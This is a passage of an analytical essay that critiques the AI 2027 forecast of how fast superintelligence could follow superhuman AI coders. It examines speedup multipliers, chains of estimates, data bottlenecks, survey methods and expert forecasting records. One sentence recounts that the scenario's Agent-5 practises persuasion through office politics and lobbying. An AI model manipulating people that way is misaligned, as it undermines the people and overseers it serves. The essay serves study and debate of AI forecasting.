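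Lambert conceded more in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in 2026. He accepts that AI is automating engineering now and will automate basic model research, including small experiments. But he still expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because losses build up as a company adds agents and chips. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. The agents also resemble one another, so they tend to propose the same solutions. The intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments become the final bottlenecks.

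Lambert's argument about limited supervision is convincing for an SC, which needs people to direct it. An SAR would set its own tasks, so the argument applies to it only if AIs are also bad at organising one another, as Lambert expects. His claim that top researchers' intuition will remain scarce looks weaker since Jaffe and Sherburn's results. But each of their problems had a single clear score, and Lambert's complaint is that agents do well on one measure while the best researchers have to balance many.

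The argument about company politics depends on incentives that could change. If extra research compute began to produce much better models, a company that kept its chips for customers would fall behind. Lambert accepts this, and argues that if investment in research were self-reinforcing, companies would make serving customers a far lower priority. He would therefore count a falling share of compute for research as evidence for his view.

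The figures needed for that test are scarce. Besides OpenAI's ratio for 2024, Lambert cites Meta, which owned about 400,000 of the relevant chips and used 16,000 of them to train Llama 3. Both figures are too old to show what companies did once agents took over much of their coding, and neither separates compute used for experiments from compute used to run AI researchers. Outsiders can't tell how close any company is to the split in AI 2027, where OpenBrain gives experiments about four times as much compute as it gives its AI workforce. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models as one of the field's three biggest unknowns, and ask companies to publish it.

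Spending shares would show only how companies choose to divide their spending, not how much research slows when compute runs short. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring that slowdown directly by giving research teams compute budgets of random sizes and comparing their progress.

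## How far is it from the best AI researcher to general superintelligence?

In the last step of the forecast, the AI goes from superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It has to meet a higher standard in AI research, because the definition of ASI compares the AI with the whole field instead of one company's staff. It also has to meet the same standard in every other kind of cognitive work, including law, medicine, persuasion and strategy.

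Kokotajlo and Lifland compare both parts with the previous step, from superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). They estimate that the first part is a little smaller than that step and the second is about half its size. Their median estimate is that both parts together would take people 95 years of work, which the AIs would complete in about two months.

### Why the whole field sets a higher bar

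The median AI professional worldwide is weaker than the median researcher at a leading company, so the company's best researcher leads the field's median by more than the company's median. Suppose the field's median professional is only as good as the company's worst researcher, who is as far below the company's median as the best researcher is above it. If one gap is the distance between the company's median and its best researcher, the best researcher leads the field's median by two gaps. The definition places ASI above the best researcher by twice that lead, or four gaps. The SIAR is already two gaps above the best researcher, so two gaps remain, the same distance as from SAR to SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the field's median professional is a bit better than the company's worst researcher, which makes the remaining distance a bit shorter.

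AI 2027 puts the research taste of the company's best researcher at 3.25 times that of its median researcher, whose taste is in turn 3 to 10 times that of the median AI researcher worldwide. These figures allow a rough check. If taste stands in for skill as a whole, and a factor of 3.25 is one jump on a logarithmic scale, a threefold difference between the two medians is 0.93 of a jump, which fits "a little less than one". A tenfold difference is almost two jumps.

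### How 1.25 jumps become 95 years

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the two parts total 1.25 jumps, then raise this to 1.5 because, they say, they expect the returns parameter, *r*, to be increasing. They probably meant "decreasing", since rising returns would make the jumps easier, and elsewhere in the forecast they expect *r* to fall.

They apply the same diminishing-returns formula as in the previous step. At the medians, people have put 15 years of research into AI software by the time of the SAR, and would have put in 33.75 by the time of the SIAR. One jump therefore multiplies the total by 2.25, and 1.5 jumps multiply it by 2.25^1.5, or 3.375:

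33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75 ≈ 80 years

Without the increase from 1.25 to 1.5, the step would take 59 years. If the company's median researcher had ten times the taste of the field's median researcher, the step would require about 2.5 jumps and take more than 200 years.

The published median is 95 years rather than 80 because the simulation varies two inputs. One is the number of jumps, which has an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. The other is the time people would need to get from an automated median researcher to an SAR, which determines how much research each jump takes. The table applies the formula to the medians and the ends of both intervals.

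| Years from automated median researcher to SAR | 0.3 jumps | 1.5 jumps | 7.5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 years | 4.4 years | 42 years |
| 5 | 9 years | 80 years | 14,700 years |
| 25 | 480 years | 18,000 years | 62 billion years |

When one input is high, the result is under 80 years only if the other is very low, so more than half of the runs exceed 80 years. Drawing the two inputs independently gives a median of about 95 years and an 80% interval close to the published one, from 2.4 to 1,000,000.

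Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top of that interval is probably too high. The number of jumps is an exponent in the formula, so a moderate error in it can turn centuries into millennia. But they also think software progress could conceivably slow dramatically before ASI if the company got no more chips. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of research would take five centuries, so the longest runs make more sense as cases where better software alone isn't enough than as literal forecasts.

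### How 250 becomes 2,000

The multiplier rises tenfold from SAR to SIAR. If every jump had the same effect, 1.25 jumps would multiply it by 10^1.25, or about 18, raising it from 250 to roughly 4,400. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the 18 to 8 because they expect *r* to fall, which gives a multiplier of 2,000. No survey question or measurement addresses this figure separately.

AI 2027 arguably allows for falling returns twice. If *r* falls, each gain in skill takes more research, which the increase from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps already covers. A lower *r* doesn't make a given level of skill less useful once an AI has it. The second adjustment slows the takeoff by only about two weeks at the medians, because most of this step passes while the multiplier is still well below its final value.

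### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue briefly that all other fields together count as only half a jump. They expect many of an AI's skills to transfer once it is extremely good at AI research, so it would need only somewhat more ability to master the rest. They think this is especially likely if its training environments teach general skills.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also agree with their critics at Epoch AI that AI research draws on a broad set of abilities, but the two sides disagree about what AI will automate first. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises Epoch's view that AIs able to automate much of research would already have automated many other remote jobs and spread through the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to automate AI research early because they have strong incentives and easy access to the data, and because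 the work depends mainly on thinking. If Epoch is right, the takeoff begins later, but fewer abilities remain to be transferred from AI research to other work when it does.

The forecast includes no separate time for learning law or medicine. The half jump is more of the same progress in AI software. In the 59-year version of the calculation, the half jump takes about 31 years of human work if it comes last. By then the multiplier is approaching 2,000, so the AIs need about ten days.

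The original milestones also have no stage for an AI that is only slightly better than the best experts in every field. The team added one in its later model. Lifland agreed on AXRP that getting from that stage to superintelligence could take a while, especially without a rapid software intelligence explosion.

### The Goodhart singularity

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, makes the most direct argument against the ten-day figure. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that AIs working inside a data centre could aim only at their own tests, so their scores would keep rising but the gains would not carry over to work outside.

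Reed's premise is that AIs get good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. He says one engineer there spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If training in one skill improved many others, he would expect AI companies to have shown it by now.

For most jobs, though, an AI has few examples to learn from. Code is unusual because the text is the work. The internet has plenty of advice about running a company or negotiating a deal, but few records of people doing these things step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doubts that AIs will learn to get dramatically more from each example, and argues that even if they did, it wouldn't help where there are no examples.

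An AI could practise in simulations instead, but its developers would still need to know whether it was getting better at the real task. Measuring this is hard even in coding. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. Success at managing a restaurant or winning an election is much harder to score.

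He adds, more tentatively, that some of the data can't exist in advance. Whether a product is good depends partly on what customers choose, so an AI would have to enter the market to find out.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because ASI is defined by comparison with people. Human founders don't know in advance what their customers will choose either. An AI could be far better than the best of them at predicting demand without being able to simulate a market.

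Scoring is a bigger problem for AI 2027, because it affects how AIs learn. There are signs of this even within AI research, where AI companies have the most data and expertise. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier roughly halved when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. Claude Fable 5 did only a little better than guessing when Baig and colleagues tested how well it judged research proposals. Both tests are small. They suggest that skill on well-scored problems carries over unevenly even to nearby work, but they don't measure how far it carries over to law or medicine.

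Board games are a less convincing example. Reed says that Claude isn't great at the card game Dominion, despite all the strategy advice online. But a computer can run Dominion, so an AI could practise against itself, as the game-playing system AlphaZero did with chess. Claude's weakness at Dominion shows that reading about a task isn't enough, but not that the practice has to take place in the outside world.

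### Better learning or more data?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees that today's methods would need huge amounts of data to automate the whole economy. But it argues that automated AI researchers working inside the data centre will probably invent a far more efficient learning algorithm first. If the algorithm learned as efficiently as people do, an AI would need only as many examples as a human trainee, which a company could collect in a few months.

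The argument depends on the difference between a trained AI and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master either game. Today's language models use the Transformer, a design that engineers developed for text but that also works for images and sound. An algorithm discovered on digital tasks could therefore work for law or medicine, even if the skills learned on those tasks did not transfer.

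People learn from far less data than AI does, which shows that much better algorithms are possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that the self-driving company Waymo needed. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, so an AI that learned as well as a person would solve much of robotics. Developers instead have to collect data on folding laundry in a thousand different homes.

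Reed doubts that AIs could find such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which evolution had when it shaped human learning. He also cites two analysts who attribute most past efficiency gains to better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought accepts that this could be true of a large part of the measured gains. It also expects AIs to learn less efficiently than people until late in the software intelligence explosion.

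However, Forethought points out that the AIs could still check their methods on some real-world tasks, and AI research is itself real work. Reed accepts that companies can also learn from their own use of AI in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work. In AI 2027's story, Agent-5 practises persuasion through office politics and lobbying. Companies have far fewer chances to practise medicine or military strategy in-house.

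Even if Forethought is right, the last step probably takes longer than AI 2027 allows. In Forethought's account, AI learns the rest of the economy's work in a separate phase after the software intelligence explosion, and its skills in distant fields may improve much more slowly during the explosion. The last step would then take a few months of data collection, rather than the ten days implied by the half jump.

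Reed expects a longer delay. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data to begin would take months. He said the first attempt to train on it would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such problems would stretch the takeoff by several years.

Superhuman coders would solve only part of this. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design its tasks. An AI could write an environment's code almost instantly but still lack knowledge of what expert work in that field looks like. McIntyre thinks this could eventually change.

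### Knowledge that needs physical experiments

Some fields also depend on physical experiments that take time. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives the example of biology, where much of the laboratory work is physical and will be slow to automate. Transformer reports that both sides mostly agree that AIs would still have to wait for results. Showing that a medicine slows ageing, for instance, might take 60 years.

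Such waits would delay cures and new products more than they would delay ASI as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it. Their definition covers cognitive tasks, and human biologists have to wait for the same trials. An AI could be far better than any human biologist at designing a trial and interpreting the results, even if the trial took as long as before.

But having to wait for results from the physical world can also slow down learning. Transformer contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute this difference to safety and practical limits on how quickly a car can repeat each round of practice. In fields where experts develop their judgement through slow feedback, an AI would have to learn more from existing records than they do, or wait for new results.

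The forecast divides every year of human-only work by the multiplier, so it can't represent time spent waiting for events in the outside world. An AI that thinks 2,000 times faster must still wait for a patient to recover or a court to reach a verdict. If the last step needed a year of such experience, the takeoff would last about 20 months instead of ten, using the median estimates. A company could shorten that delay by starting to collect the data before it had an SIAR.

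## How much does the answer change when the inputs change?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of about a year is the median from a simulation that repeats the calculation with different human-only times. In their published results, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives by July 2027 (80% interval March 2027 to March 2028), the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) by November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034), and artificial superintelligence (ASI) by April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100).

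The spread is heavily skewed toward later dates, and it grows with each step. Measured from the superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, the time to reach the SAR at the slow end of the interval is about three times the median. The ratio is about ten for the SIAR and more than sixty for ASI. At the fast end, a run can reach ASI at most thirteen months before the median date.

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish only medians and intervals for these dates. A rough calculation from their input distributions reproduces the median of about thirteen months, and suggests that about a quarter of runs take more than ten years to reach ASI and about a sixth have not reached it by 2100. Lifland's more recent estimate also has a long right tail. On AXRP, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more for the time from an automated coder, a somewhat weaker milestone than the SC,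 to superintelligence.

The slow runs are easy to overlook in the forecast's chart. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman was puzzled that the legend gives a 90th percentile after 2100 for ASI while the curve seems to fall to zero around the start of 2032. The late runs are probably spread too thinly to show up. If roughly 9% of runs end between 2037 and 2100, that is about 0.14% a year, while around the chart's peak half of all runs end within thirteen months.

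### Why the slow runs are so slow

Most of the tail comes from the last step, from SIAR to ASI, because the number of jumps in that step is an exponent in the formula for human-only time. Each jump is as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. With every other input at its median, raising the number of jumps from 0.3 to 7.5 (the ends of its 80% interval) lengthens the last step from less than a week to about 25 years.

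The size of each jump is uncertain too. If both inputs are at the top of their intervals, the last step takes 62 billion years of human research, or more than 100 million calendar years after the multipliers are applied. Any run that needs more than about 43,000 years of human-only research after the SIAR finishes after 2100.

These enormous numbers don't affect the median, because a run that takes 40 years and one that takes 40 million both count as slower than the middle run. But the average duration is infinite when the exponent has a lognormal distribution, so the average of a sample of runs would mostly depend on the single slowest one. The median can therefore be a year even when there is a substantial chance of many decades, and someone planning for AI needs to know both the median and that chance.

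The simulation also has no way for progress to stop. Each run has a finite amount of work left and a multiplier of at least 5, so it eventually reaches ASI.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly models the possibility that progress does not accelerate. Its model also holds compute and human staff fixed, but progress accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in two ways: the share of research tasks it can do, and how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. When the paper draws its inputs at random from their estimated ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of draws.

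The paper also measures how much each input matters. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The acceleration happens in none of the draws where efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it is in its fastest fifth. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish no such breakdown, although Lifland said on AXRP that their result is very sensitive to its parameters.

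### What stays the same in every run

The simulation varies how much work remains but fixes the AI speedup multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. It also assumes the company never gets more chips for training or experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland list both simplifications among the forecast's limitations and attribute them to a lack of time.

Fixing the multipliers makes the distribution too narrow. The SAR's multiplier of 25 comes from a survey-based chain of estimates with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The later multipliers are multiples of the SAR's, so an error in it affects every step in the same direction rather than averaging out. With median human-only times, an SAR multiplier of 139 would shorten the takeoff to about four months, and one of 8 would lengthen it to about two years. Varying the SC's multiplier across its own interval, 3.4 to 10, only moves the total between about 0.7 and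 1 year.

Adding uncertainty about the multipliers would leave the median roughly where it is if the true values were equally likely to be higher or lower by the same factor. But the evidence discussed earlier leans towards lower values for the SAR, such as 12 or 8, which would move the median later.

The fixed-compute assumption has the opposite effect. More chips would allow bigger training runs and more experiments, but the median would be only slightly earlier because a takeoff of about a year leaves little time to install them. The slow simulations would change far more. A company that needed 40 years with its original chips would actually add more and better chips over that time, and extra compute keeps improving an AI's ability even when good new ideas have become rare.

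It's hard to say how much of the tail this would remove. Lifland expects compute growth to slow considerably within a few years if AI hasn't automated much by then, because companies can't keep raising investment at the recent pace, so some slow runs would stay slow. But the dates after 2100 account only for software improvements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't offer them as a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive if chip production continued.

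The fast runs may also be too fast because they leave hardly any time to train a better model. At the low end of its interval, the step from SIAR to ASI takes about four days. According to a footnote in the forecast, AIs in the story generally aren't retrained from scratch after the SC, though OpenBrain sometimes distils one model into another before training continues. In a 2026 update to its later model, the AI Futures Project added the training needed to apply software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. If each of the three steps had to include even one extra month of training, the shortest possible takeoff would be three months, which is about where the forecast's 80% interval begins.

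### Changing the speedups

We can test other multipliers with the interpolation formula used earlier to convert human-only years to calendar years. The figures below come from applying that formula to Kokotajlo and Lifland's median human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years, and are not their own calculations.

| Multipliers | SC to SAR (years) | SAR to SIAR (years) | SIAR to ASI (years) | Total (years) |
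|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (5, 25, 250, 2,000) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| SC's halved to 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| SAR's cut to 12, later ones in proportion | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| All halved | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Rise stops at 250 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Rise stops at 100 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Rise stops at 25 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| No rise above 5 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 19 | 24 |

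The totals are sums of medians, so they are somewhat shorter than the simulation's median would be. In the row with every multiplier halved, each simulated run would take exactly twice as long, so the median would go from thirteen months to twenty-six and ASI would arrive around May 2029. Someone who accepts the human-only times but thinks AI 2027 overstates every speedup by a factor of two would therefore still expect a takeoff of about two years.

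The modeled time to superintelligence depends mostly on how much the multiplier grows. Halving the multiplier's starting value adds less than three months, whereas keeping it at 5 adds about 23 years. Newman likewise concluded that AI 2027's short timelines depend on AI speeding up research by very large factors.

Once the multiplier is high enough, further growth hardly shortens the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss the objection that the multiplier must level off somewhere, perhaps below 1,000. They agree that it must level off, but say a plateau at 1,000 would change little, even though the multiplier reaches a million by 2035 in the story. This fits the formula, in which a plateau at 1,000 adds only about three days to the median takeoff, and a plateau at 100 still leaves it under two years.

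The takeoff becomes much longer if the multiplier stops rising near 25. The last step alone then takes almost four years, because 95 years of human work remain and research no longer gets faster. This could happen if AIs kept getting better at AI research but a shortage of experiments cancelled the benefit. The earlier example, with equal weights on compute and labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, had a ceiling of 16, which would make the takeoff last about seven and a half years. The dispute over research taste and experiment compute therefore matters more for the length of the takeoff than whether the SC's multiplier is 5 or 2.5.

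### How an early error spreads

The table above keeps the human-only times fixed, but Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the two later ones from their estimate of the first.

At the medians, the 5 years from an automated median researcher to an SAR increase the total research ever done on AI software from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Going from SAR to SIAR takes two more increases by the same factor. The 1.5 jumps from SIAR to ASI take another three, which makes six in all:

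10 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 114 years

An error in the factor is therefore raised to the sixth power. If the first 5 years were really 10, the factor would be 2, and the total would grow 64-fold instead of about 11-fold.

The next table shows how the takeoff changes with the first estimate. It adds one year to that estimate to get the time from the median researcher to an SAR, then calculates the other steps from that time using the published multipliers.

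| Human-only years, SC to SAR | Human-only years, SAR to SIAR | Human-only years, SIAR to ASI | Takeoff in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 26 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 19 | 80 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 170 | 3,700 | 10 |

The row for 4 years gives slightly less than the earlier 0.86 because it uses the formula's 80 years for the last step instead of the simulated median of 95. Doubling the first estimate from 4 years to 8 makes the takeoff almost three times as long, and doubling it again to 16 makes it nearly five times longer still. The last step takes less than a fifth of the calendar time at the medians, but more than half in the row for 16 years. An error of 4 years in the first step's estimate becomes one of about 320 years in the last step's, and an error of 12 years becomes one of more than 3,000.

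The simulation ties the second step to the first estimate less rigidly than the table, which copies the estimate over. It draws the time from SC to SAR and the time from median researcher to SAR separately, with a correlation of 0.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the two times shouldn't match perfectly. If the SC arrives with good research taste, AI must have matched the median researcher well before then, so the time from median researcher to SC is longer and the time from SC to SAR is shorter. And if the first SC is already an SAR, the time from SC to SAR is zero, but AI still took some time to get from median researcher to SAR.

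A correlation of 0.8 is still strong enough that slow steps tend to occur in the same run. Suppose the first step needs 10 human-only years, the top of its interval. If the correlation applies to the logarithms of the two times, the typical time from median researcher to SAR rises from 5 years to about 18. The step from SAR to SIAR then takes around three calendar years instead of four months. The last step takes about eight years with the median number of jumps, since the formula starts it from the total research done by then. With no correlation, a slow first step would not make the others more likely to be slow, and in most such runs they would still be short.

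The result also depends on the starting total of 10 years, and a smaller total makes the takeoff longer. The median takeoff is about 1.3 years with a starting total of 5 years and about 0.7 years with a total of 20. This is because five more years of research double a total of 5 but increase a total of 20 by only a quarter, and the formula requires the later steps to repeat the same proportional increase.

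If both estimates are wrong in the direction that lengthens the takeoff, the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects. Starting from a takeoff of 0.83 years, halving the initial total adds half a year, and doubling the time from SC to SAR adds 1.4 years. Making both changes adds more than five years, for a takeoff of about 6.2 years. Doubling the total and halving the time from SC to SAR shortens the takeoff by only about six months.

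Newman argued that AI 2027's guesses mostly depend on earlier ones, with few independent checks, so confidence in the result should be substantially lower than in any one step. The arithmetic also shows that mistakes of similar size can lengthen the takeoff by far more than they can shorten it.

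## How far can numbers drawn from guesses and small surveys be trusted?

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed most of the main inputs to the takeoff forecast, calculated several more from those guesses, and used small surveys for some of the multipliers, but they measured none of the main inputs.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the SC | March 2027 | The story |
| Chance that the first SC is already an SAR | 15% | Guess |
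| Human-only time, SC to SAR | 4 years | Guess, after weighing several cases |
| Human-only time, automated median researcher to SAR | 5 years | Guess, adding a year to the 4 |
| Research done before AI matches the median researcher | 10 years | Quick estimate |
| Correlation between the two human-only times above | 0.8 | Guess |
| Human-only time, SAR to SIAR | 19 years | Formula, using the 5 and the 10 |
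| Jumps from SIAR to ASI | 1.5 | Guess |
| Human-only time, SIAR to ASI | 95 years | Formula, using the guesses above |
| SC's multiplier | 5 | Guess, from five guessed ranges |
| SAR's multiplier | 25 | Surveys combined with guesses |
| SIAR's multiplier | 250 | The 25 and a survey answer |
| ASI's multiplier | 2,000 | Formula, lowered by a guess |

The calculation of the figure of 25 uses the claim that about half of current AI progress comes from compute. That claim is the closest thing to a measurement.

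Many of these numbers are one person's judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that each of them chose some of the parameters because they had no time to estimate every one independently. They say the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both find the overall distributions plausible.

The surveys of researchers covered only the multipliers, not the human-only times. A mistake in those times matters more, because the later ones depend on the first.

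### Who answered the surveys

The answers behind the 25 and the 250 came mainly from three small groups: Forethought's five interviewees, five people on Slack, and eight of the authors' friends at AI companies. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and warns that their views best represent researchers who expect relatively quick AI progress over the next decade. In its report, Forethought thanks Lifland and Romeo Dean, another author of AI 2027, for feedback, so the interviews aren't entirely separate from the team that used them.

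Five answers would leave a lot of uncertainty even if the interviewees were a random sample. Each would have an even chance of answering above the median of all researchers, so the chance that all five fall on the same side of it would be one in sixteen. The full range of their answers, from 1.5 to 20 times, would therefore be a 94% confidence interval for that median. Kokotajlo and Lifland use almost the same range when they calculate the multiplier, but the simulation keeps only the final figure of 25.

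To their credit, they also made an initial estimate of the gap between best and median staff, then dropped it when their friends' median answer was higher. Elsewhere they favoured their own expectations, as when they lowered the Slack poll's 60% to 40% and set aside the result of 417.

Each of these choices is defensible, but forecasters who correct only the results that surprise them may end up close to their initial estimates. Psychologists have a related concept called anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a number they already have in mind. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who saw it stop at a low one.

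Respondents also had more experience to draw on for some questions than for others. Researchers know roughly what they would do with more chips, and they have seen how their best colleagues work. But nobody has worked at a company with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster. Developers have misjudged how much even today's AI tools speed up their own work.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, recommends carefully defining the quantity a survey asks about and asking managers or productivity researchers before individual staff. AI 2027's survey went to researchers and engineers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give only a paraphrase of the question. But METR also notes that surveys can address questions that would otherwise be intractable. The effect of an SAR is one such question, since no SAR exists to test.

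### Do the answers fit together?

The interviewees estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. Multiplying these estimates together gives an average overall gain of a factor of about 14, compared with a direct estimate of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland were not surprised by the discrepancy, given how little time the interviewees had spent thinking about the question.

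The table multiplies only the gains to which each interviewee attached a number.

| Interviewee | Separate gains multiplied together | Direct estimate of overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 (fewer bugs only) | 3.3 |
| 3 | 400 to 20,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 to 25 (bugs and design only) | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 3 to 10 |

Most of the separate gains cover only the experimental part of a project, so the columns needn't match exactly. Still, the third interviewee seems to account for most of the gap between 14 and 5. The middle of that person's range is about 2,800. If Kokotajlo and Lifland used a similar figure, the average for the other four is roughly 3.7, close to the 3.5 from their direct answers.

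The other four interviewees' answers are still not all consistent. The fifth interviewee's direct estimate is at least twice the product of the separate gains. The second credited four technical improvements, such as changes to the architecture, with a doubling each, which would multiply to 16, almost five times the direct estimate. Two interviewees also answered partly in words ("massively speeds things up"), so the 14 depends on how Kokotajlo and Lifland handled those answers.

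The interview script may have encouraged high answers about the separate gains. The interviewer read out possible ways around the compute bottleneck one by one and asked how big each gain would be. The interviewer had no similar list of things that might slow research down, but asked about any other bottlenecks.

The interviewees disagree about whether the speedup would grow over time, which may matter more for a takeoff forecast. By the first interviewee's figures, the first three years' worth of progress would go 1.5 times as fast as normal, and the last twenty of thirty years' worth would go more than 3 times as fast. By the fourth's, the first three years' worth would go 10 times as fast and the next seven about twice as fast. The average of 5 doesn't show this disagreement, whereas AI 2027's multipliers rise at every step.

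Wording can change such answers too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which answers differed hugely depending on how the question was framed. Some respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by a certain year, and others gave the year by which that probability would reach a certain level. The survey also found a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for full automation of all occupations, even though machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job.

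### What the outside forecasters add

The only outside forecasts in the takeoff supplement come from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Its forecasters included a former cognitive scientist, a mathematician with a strong forecasting record and an AI policy researcher.

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland, median (range) | FutureSearch, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1), four forecasters |
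| SAR to SIAR | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 5.6) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1), three forecasters |

FutureSearch's medians add up to about a year and a half from SC to SIAR, compared with a little over seven months for Kokotajlo and Lifland. At that pace, an SC in March 2027 would lead to an SIAR around October 2028. But FutureSearch gave much less weight to a very slow second step. Its upper figure for that step is about two years, compared with more than five for Kokotajlo and Lifland. FutureSearch published no forecast for the step from SIAR to ASI, which has the widest range of all.

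In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain why the company expected slower progress. They argue that experiments can take weeks or months to produce results and that researchers need a lot of context about their organisation and the outside world. They also doubt that many companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use. They call the whole set of scenarios "quite speculative" and report disagreements within their group.

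FutureSearch did not make its forecast independently of the AI 2027 team. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Schwarz recalls a meeting in Berkeley where Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their models of when the SC would arrive. The FutureSearch forecasters then produced their own adaptations. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz adds that FutureSearch adopted the AI 2027 team's method for that forecast and used the team's published code to test different assumptions.

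When people who have read the same material agree on an answer, it shows that the inputs look reasonable to others who accept the method, but not that the method is right. The companion forecast contained an error about diminishing returns that its authors found only later, and anyone who reused its code would have copied the error.

Disagreement is more informative here because the FutureSearch forecasters had heard the authors' case and still expected the second step to take about three times as long. Forecasters who had started from a different method might have disagreed by more, in either direction.

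The forecasters published a second estimate of the SC's date that allowed for things their models left out. Schwarz reports that this adjustment moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030, the median of a third forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033. The takeoff forecast has no such second estimate, so its median of about a year comes directly from the simulation.

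### How well have experts forecast AI progress?

The evidence so far suggests that experts have been too cautious in forecasting AI progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a forecasting tournament that 169 people took part in in 2022. Some were experts in a field and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. It reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, and that both underestimated AI progress.

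More recent forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

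This record is a reason not to side with FutureSearch just because its forecasts are slower. But it covers test scores, which can rise quickly without showing how much AI would speed up research. The tournament also gives little reason to think that experts predict better than skilled generalists, which matters because AI 2027's surveys rely on the respondents' inside knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open how accuracy over a few years relates to forecasts of long-term risks.

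Experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A range based on one person's judgement would therefore leave out about half of the variance, even if that person judged their own uncertainty correctly. In practice, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

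AI 2027's interval for the human-only time from SC to SAR is 1.5 to 10 years. If the same proportions hold here, other experts' views would widen it to roughly 1 to 15 years. The wider interval would matter because the later steps magnify a high first estimate.

### Where critics think the estimate is weak

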